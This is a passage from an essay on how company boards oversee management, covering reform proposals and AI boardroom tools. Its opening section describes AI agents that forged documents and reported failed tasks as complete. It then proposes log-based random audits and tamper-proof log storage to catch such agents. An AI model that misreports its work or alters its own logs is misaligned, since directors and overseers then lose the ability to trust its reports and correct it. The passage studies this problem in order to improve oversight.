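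A log would have exposed most of the deceptions described here. The agents that forged documents left a record of writing a file without first downloading one successfully. Someone who checked only that the file existed would have been fooled. Ash's log would have contained no development work. Andon Labs' founders told Observer, in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, that they are already "monitoring every interaction, analyzing the traces". OpenAI reported in September that it was broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

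Nobody has to read every entry. In the earlier example, 31 of the 981 tasks that the agent reported as complete had failed, or 3.2%. The chance that a random check finds at least one of them is 1 − 0.968ⁿ, where n is the number of reports checked:

| Reports checked against the log | Chance of finding a concealed failure |
|---|---|
| 20 | 48% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 96% |

At five minutes each, 100 checks would take a little over eight hours, which is too long for a non-executive director but a modest job for an internal auditor. One confirmed case would justify a closer look at the rest. Random checks are less useful for catching a single disastrous failure, so someone should also check every report that a large decision depends on.

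Logs have gaps, however. They record only what happens inside the software, so the warnings given offline at Andon Market would have been missing until somebody typed them in. They also don't show omissions clearly. A reader of Luna's log could tell that it ignored the attendance policy only by noticing that it went weeks without looking the policy up. And if an agent can edit or delete its own log, the log is no more reliable than the agent's report, so the company should store it where the agent can't change it.

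Many logs include an agent's written reasoning, which needs to be read more cautiously than the record of what the agent did with its tools, because that record is harder to dispute. A line such as "the user will not notice" would be alarming, but the absence of such a line proves very little.

Finally, monitoring doesn't guarantee that anyone acts. Andon Labs had Luna's logs throughout the weeks when the employee kept arriving late. It may have held back on purpose, since it wanted to see what Luna would do, but a busy manager could let a problem run just as long by accident. Enron's Audit Committee never asked for approval forms that were only a few pages long, and an agent's log for a quarter could run to many thousands of lines. A board that wants the log checked would need to decide in advance who will check it, and make sure that person doesn't report to the manager who runs the agent.

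## Giving directors their own staff, information and AI

Most boards have no staff of their own who could check an agent's logs. Internal auditors often report to the audit committee, but they are employees whose careers may depend on the managers they examine. A full-time analyst working only for the board would have about 2,000 hours a year, as much as six or seven directors who each work 300 hours, and could read the average board pack in a day. Before language models could write a board paper, legal scholars had proposed several ways to give boards this kind of help.

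### A few directors with analysts of their own

Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, describe non-executive directors at American companies as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". The last phrase means that directors' pay hardly depends on how well they do the job. JPMorgan Chase is their main example. Between 1976 and 2017, partly through mergers, the bank's revenue grew 55-fold to $99.6 billion and its staff 26-fold to 252,539. Over much the same period its board shrank from 24 directors to about 12, because small boards were thought to monitor better. The bank later lost $6.2 billion on trades that were supposed to reduce its risk.

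A board can't easily grow with the company. Extra directors make discussion harder, and extra committees mean each director knows about only part of the business. Much longer hours would require much higher pay, which could make directors less independent. Gilson and Gordon think directors therefore rely heavily on the share price, because it is the main measure of performance that doesn't come from management.

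Their alternative borrows from private equity firms, which buy companies, try to improve them and then sell them. The board of a company owned by one of these firms rarely has more than six members, including the chief executive, one or two people who arranged the purchase, one or two "operators" who follow management's work closely, and an outsider who knows the industry. An operator sets the agenda and gathers the information. The board sometimes meets weekly and can dismiss the chief executive. The private equity firm's staff spend thousands of hours a year on the company.

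Nine independent directors who each work 300 hours a year spend 2,700 hours in total. But they spend much of that time reading the same papers and sitting in the same meetings, whereas analysts can divide up the work and look at the company's own data.

Board 3.0 would add a few directors of this kind to a listed company's board. They would be mid-career, receive most of their pay in long-term shares, and serve for a limited term so that management has less chance to win them over. They would sit on a new Strategy Review Committee, supported by an office of analysts inside the company. The other directors would continue to oversee the accounts, pay and compliance.

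Gilson and Gordon accept that this would be expensive and could cause friction with management, so they want it to be optional. The evidence for it is indirect. Private equity firms have also profited from debt, tax relief and breaking up conglomerates. Gilson and Gordon argue that these gains have dwindled, but they say only that the boards seem to be associated with success. A private equity firm also owns the company and employs its own analysts, whereas the analysts at a listed company would work for the business they were examining.

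The new directors would also concentrate on strategy and operations. At Star Entertainment, part-time directors on a compliance committee would probably still have overseen the money-laundering risks.

### Hiring a firm to act as the board

Henderson and Bainbridge (2013) go further and propose that shareholders should be able to elect a firm as the whole board. In *Boards-R-Us*, a summary of their article published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they compare today's directors to a loose group of sole proprietors. Under their proposal, a chief executive who needed a decision would go to a contact at the board firm, who could call on its specialists. The firm's reputation would depend on how its clients did, so shareholders could compare it with its rivals.

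American state laws require directors to be human beings, so the idea remains untested there. Stevelman and Haan (2019), in *Board Governance for the Twenty-First Century*, raise several objections:

- The specialists would owe their loyalty to the board firm, not to the company whose affairs they were deciding.
- They would deliberate inside the board firm, so there might be no board minutes for a court to examine.
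- Competition law would stop the firm from serving rival companies, although its knowledge of an industry would be most useful there.
- A handful of firms might end up governing much of the economy, and each would need a board of its own.

They also doubt that the fees would be high enough. Disney paid its directors about $3.5 million in total in 2017. A board firm would need 284 clients paying that much to earn $1 billion a year, as the largest law firms do. But it wouldn't have to be that big. At an assumed $500 an hour, that fee would pay for 7,000 hours of work, more than twice what ten ordinary directors put in a year.

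Loyalty seems a more serious problem than cost. Arthur Andersen had specialists and a reputation to protect, but its partners did not tell Enron's Audit Committee about their concerns over the company's partnerships. A board firm that wanted to keep a client might be just as reluctant to upset the client's chief executive, and would still depend on that person for much of its information. Henderson and Bainbridge themselves point out that a board firm could be used to make managers more powerful.

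### Information that does not come through management

Howard Schultz, who built Starbucks, stepped down as chief executive in 2000 and stayed on as chair. He later admitted missing the company's strategic mistakes and said, "I should have known more." In *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom*, Sharpe (2013) uses his case to argue that reformers pay too much attention to who sits on the board and who chairs it. Several studies found little or no connection between a company's performance and having a chair who is not also the chief executive.

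Stevelman and Haan still want to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, because a chief executive shouldn't run the meetings of the board that judges them. That is a good reason, but a separate chair doesn't give the board any new information.

Sharpe proposes three sources of information that management would not filter. Directors could search the company's databases year-round for sales reports, customer complaints and departmental budgets. Employees produce these records in their normal work, so nobody has tailored them to the board. The company could appoint a board ombudsperson, an employee who hears the concerns of staff and reports directly to the board. Directors could also talk freely to staff and customers and visit the company's sites.

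Chief executives may well resist. Sharpe cites a 2001 survey of 132 of them, in which almost half of the North Americans did not agree that directors should have access to employees and facilities outside the boardroom. Another quarter were unsure. Sharpe suggests that directors tell the chief executive about such meetings afterwards, and that a law or code of practice require this access so that no director has to demand it.

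Employees may suspect the ombudsperson of spying for management. Directors could also fail to use the information available to them. The board of Tyco, an industrial conglomerate, knew that the company was lending money to its executives, but did not look into the terms or check whether the chief executive had repaid his loans. Sharpe hopes that directors will absorb more if they can read a little at a time throughout the year, but admits that some will still be too busy.

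A permanent office could do some of the directors' reading. Stevelman and Haan support a proposal by Kobi Kastiel and Yaron Nili for a "board suite", an office that answers to the board and collects information from across the company. They suggest it could grow out of the company secretary's office. At Star, that would have put Paula Martin, the company secretary, in charge, so the power to appoint and dismiss the office's head would need to belong to the board alone. The office could also check AI agents' reports against their logs.

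### AI that reads more than the board papers

Sharpe's databases would give part-time directors even more to read, but AI could search them in seconds. In a Stanford University essay, *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) expect this to reduce the information gap between directors and management. A director could ask an AI tool which questions to raise on each agenda item, or have it compare the company with its competitors. During a meeting, the pay committee could compare the chief executive's pay with pay at a different group of companies, instead of waiting for a consultant to redo the analysis. The audit committee could use AI to search for fraud and weak financial controls.

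DeNicola and colleagues report that 35% of the 556 directors in PwC's 2025 survey said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight. How much this adds to what directors know depends on what the AI can read. For the late warehouse, it might find the following.

| What the tool reads | What it might find | Whose cooperation the director needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Lawsuits by the builder's unpaid suppliers | Nobody's |
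| Current and past board papers | A completion date that has moved three times | Whoever runs the board's software |
| The company's own records | Invoices that the reported cost leaves out | Management's |

Directors could always look up the builder themselves, but few had the time. Now they can do it in minutes, without telling management. The third kind of access would be much more valuable, because it could reveal what management has left out of the papers. It could have shown Star's directors the full KPMG reports. Larcker and colleagues write that, in theory, a tool connected to all of a company's data would let directors find out practically anything.

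They add that directors may not want this. A director who comes across a warning sign must look into it, and an AI tool might produce dozens, each with a written record. Star's non-executive directors won their case partly because the most serious facts had never reached them. A director who could have found those facts with a single search would be in a weaker position. Boards may therefore prefer to block their own access to some data. That might be sensible for personal or commercially sensitive records, but it would also make it easy for directors to avoid bad news.

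Larcker and colleagues also expect AI to increase the time that directors spend on preparation, while sellers of board software promise the opposite. Companies that gave directors much more information reported that preparation took longer, because everyone then expected directors to be better prepared. Larcker and Tayan had studied one such company, Netflix. If the same happens with AI, directors will be better informed but still short of time.

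Executives can use AI to prepare too. A manager can ask it for the weakest points in a proposal and practise answering questions about them before the meeting. Birchall reports that some executives are experimenting with digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult board discussions. Rehearsal may lead managers to fix a bad proposal, but it could also make live questions a less reliable test of whether they understand the subject.

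The Stanford essay is a forecast and does not test any of these effects. It also says little about who would choose the AI tool and connect it to the company's data.

### Who chooses and configures the software

Enriques and Zetzsche, in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, argued in 2020 that technology would not free boards from their dependence on management. The fallacy in their title is to compare flawed human beings with an imaginary perfect machine. Their argument has four steps:

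1. Management usually controls a company's technology. The chief information officer, for example, normally reports to the chief executive or the finance chief.
2. Suppliers know who makes the buying decision and design their products to please that person.
3. The software therefore tends to reflect management's interests, both in the data it uses and in how it presents the results.
4. Directors are used to questioning what an executive tells them, but may be less suspicious of a machine that seems objective.

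They give the example of software that designs the chief executive's pay. If management influences which data the software uses, it may produce a package that is perfect from management's point of view.

A story in Birchall's article fits the second step. Brian Stafford, who runs the board-software company Diligent, described its new AI product to a chief executive, who said, "I'd immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI." The chief executive then asked whether the product could cost half as much as a director, and explained, "I want to make them nervous." The chief executive was partly joking, but the potential customer was the person the board is supposed to oversee.

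The second step has weakened since 2020. A general-purpose language model isn't built to suit one company's managers, and a director can put the same public question to several models. The other steps still apply to confidential information. DeNicola and colleagues sensibly advise directors to use only secure, company-approved systems, but the company's technology staff will then usually decide what data those systems can access.

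DeNicola and colleagues also recommend that boards develop their rules on AI together with the chief executive and management. They suggest that lawyers consider whether management should review the questions directors type into the system. Management review could discourage the most important questions. For example, a director who suspects the finance chief of hiding losses is unlikely to ask about it in a system that the finance chief's colleagues can read. The chair or a board office could keep the records of directors' questions instead.

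Developers can also weaken a tool unintentionally through the data they choose. Enriques and Zetzsche note that developers have often trained compliance software on about half a million emails from Enron, mostly written by senior managers. Enron was so unusual that software trained on its emails may be poor at spotting trouble elsewhere. At the American bank Wells Fargo, where employees opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' knowledge, the fraud began in the retail sales department. Software that scanned only senior managers' messages or board papers could easily have missed it.

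Enriques and Zetzsche want a board committee to oversee this technology. In *Time for boards to take control of tech governance*, Enriques adds that listed companies should have to disclose whether they have such a committee or some other arrangement. Disclosure would cost companies little, but shareholders would learn only that a committee exists. The committee would still need someone who could find out which data the software leaves out.

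### The Lloyds agent and SKAI

Lloyds Banking Group's agent, which became public in April 2026, shows how such a tool can serve more than one party's interests. Quinn's *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* reports that Board Intelligence developed it and that the bank gave it access to confidential material. Its tasks include summarising and analysing data, reducing errors in the board's decisions and strengthening oversight of risk. ScotlandIS's *Lloyds Banking Group becomes first FTSE 100 firm to bring AI into the boardroom* adds that it can advise on cybersecurity, sustainability, financial analysis and acquisitions. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, told Retail Banker International that Lloyds was trialling AI tools to help it prepare for discussions.

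The bank brought in the agent, and both executives and directors use it, so it does not advise the non-executive directors alone. One advantage of sharing it is that both sides can check the same analysis. But an executive could also give the agent a draft paper and see which questions it suggests before any director does.

"Confidential material" could mean only the board papers, or it could include the bank's underlying records. If the agent reads only the papers, it misses whatever they leave out. If it also reads the records, the directors' independence depends on who limits its access and who can see the questions they ask it.

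In 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, appointed its AI system, SKAI, to its board with the right to vote. Birchall quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law. SKAI was still on the board in 2026, but a company filing describes the arrangement as a pilot.

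The fund supplied SKAI, although SKAI's vote makes it look more independent than the Lloyds agent. If the fund's managers choose SKAI's data or write its instructions, they could influence one of the board's votes without telling SKAI how to vote. Even without that influence, an AI that reads only management's papers would base its vote on the same incomplete facts as the rest of the board.

Another problem with giving SKAI a vote is that nobody can hold a bot personally responsible in law, as Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall. After a disaster, a court can fine a human director or ban them from running companies, as happened to two of Star's executives, but neither penalty would work on software. Someone else would have to take responsibility, presumably the people who appointed the AI or followed its advice.

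Other organisations have brought AI systems into the boardroom without giving them a vote, which the systems don't need in order to present an analysis to the board. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* describes Aiden Insight, which International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi appointed as a non-voting observer in 2024, and Alice Ing, a virtual adviser that helps the board of the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales with property questions. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but that this was very uncommon. Even Pippa Begg, whose company built the Lloyds agent, calls a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

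### AI that argues against a proposal

Some directors who have the facts still don't speak up because, as Mace found, they fear looking foolish or seeming rude. AI could help with both fears, since a director can try out a basic question in private and use the software to raise an awkward objection.

Stafford describes a company that makes many acquisitions, where one director asks AI to argue against every deal. He also mentions a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor, who buys shares and then campaigns for change. McEnteggart told Birchall that a director she has known for years now asks questions they would never have asked before. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock. These accounts are anecdotal, and Stafford and McEnteggart both work for companies that serve boards, but these are modest and plausible uses of AI.

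Directors may also find an objection from AI easier to ignore. The director who wants to see the builder's accounts can press the point, ask for it to go in the minutes or vote against the funding. If AI raises the same objection and no director takes it up, the discussion will move on. It would work better for the chair to ask one director to read the AI's case and present the parts they find convincing.

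Freebairn worries that AI could itself cause groupthink if directors rely too heavily on a tool that few of them understand. The danger is greater if everybody uses the same model, because they will share its errors. It is safer for directors to ask the AI for arguments against a proposal than to ask it whether to approve the proposal, because they can judge each argument for themselves.

### What each remedy would relieve

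These proposals address different problems, and some would ease one while worsening another. The table gives a rough judgement of each proposal, including simpler measures that need no new kind of director.

| Remedy | Reading time | Access to raw records | Independence from management | Willingness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter papers | Saves time | None | No change | Perhaps a little more |
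| AI that reads the board papers | Saves time, with errors | None | Some, if directors control it | More, if it suggests questions |
| AI that reads company records | May take more time | High | Depends on who configures it | More, if it finds problems |
| Board 3.0 | More time for a few directors | High | Better, but the analysts are employees | Probably more |
| A firm as the board | More time | Depends on the contract | Uncertain | Depends on its fear of losing the client |
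| A board office | Saves time | High | High, if only the board can dismiss its head | Indirect help |
| Direct access to staff | Takes time | Some | High | More, if staff speak freely |
| Disclosure of AI use | Little change | None | No change | Directors know what to check |

Shorter papers are the easiest change to arrange. A limit of about 120 pages would let a director read the whole pack in the time they typically set aside. But brevity isn't enough, as Enron's first Raptor showed. Directors would still need access to the full documents.

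Talking directly with staff takes directors little besides time, and Stevelman and Haan think it might even improve morale. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin found that companies lost value after boards moved more work to committees without executives. This loosely supports more contact with staff, though the finding concerned executives on the board, not ordinary employees. At Enron, wider contact would at least have given worried employees a chance to speak to directors.

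Disclosing AI use also takes little effort, and a note of who checked an AI-drafted summary helps a director decide whether to read the original. Directors should disclose their own use too, because a company secretary who doesn't know which tools they use can't warn them about a tool's weaknesses or tell when several directors are relying on the same one.

A company can also penalise executives who conceal information from the board. Stevelman and Haan suggest adding a duty of candour to the company's code of ethics, requiring the chief executive to tell the board any fact important to its work. The company could refuse severance pay to a chief executive who broke this duty. They point to CBS, the American broadcaster, which in 2018 denied its former chief executive Les Moonves a $120 million payment. Like the Australian duty of care, this duty would not need a list of reportable problems,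 though people would still argue about which facts were important enough to report.

A small board office is probably the best value for a large company. One or two people could find out what a summary leaves out, decide with the chair which records the directors' AI may search, and keep directors' questions private from management. Their salaries would be small compared with the $3.5 million Disney paid its directors in 2017. A smaller company might not be able to justify even one full-time post, but it could still give its chair the right to open any document mentioned in a board paper and to call the person who wrote it.
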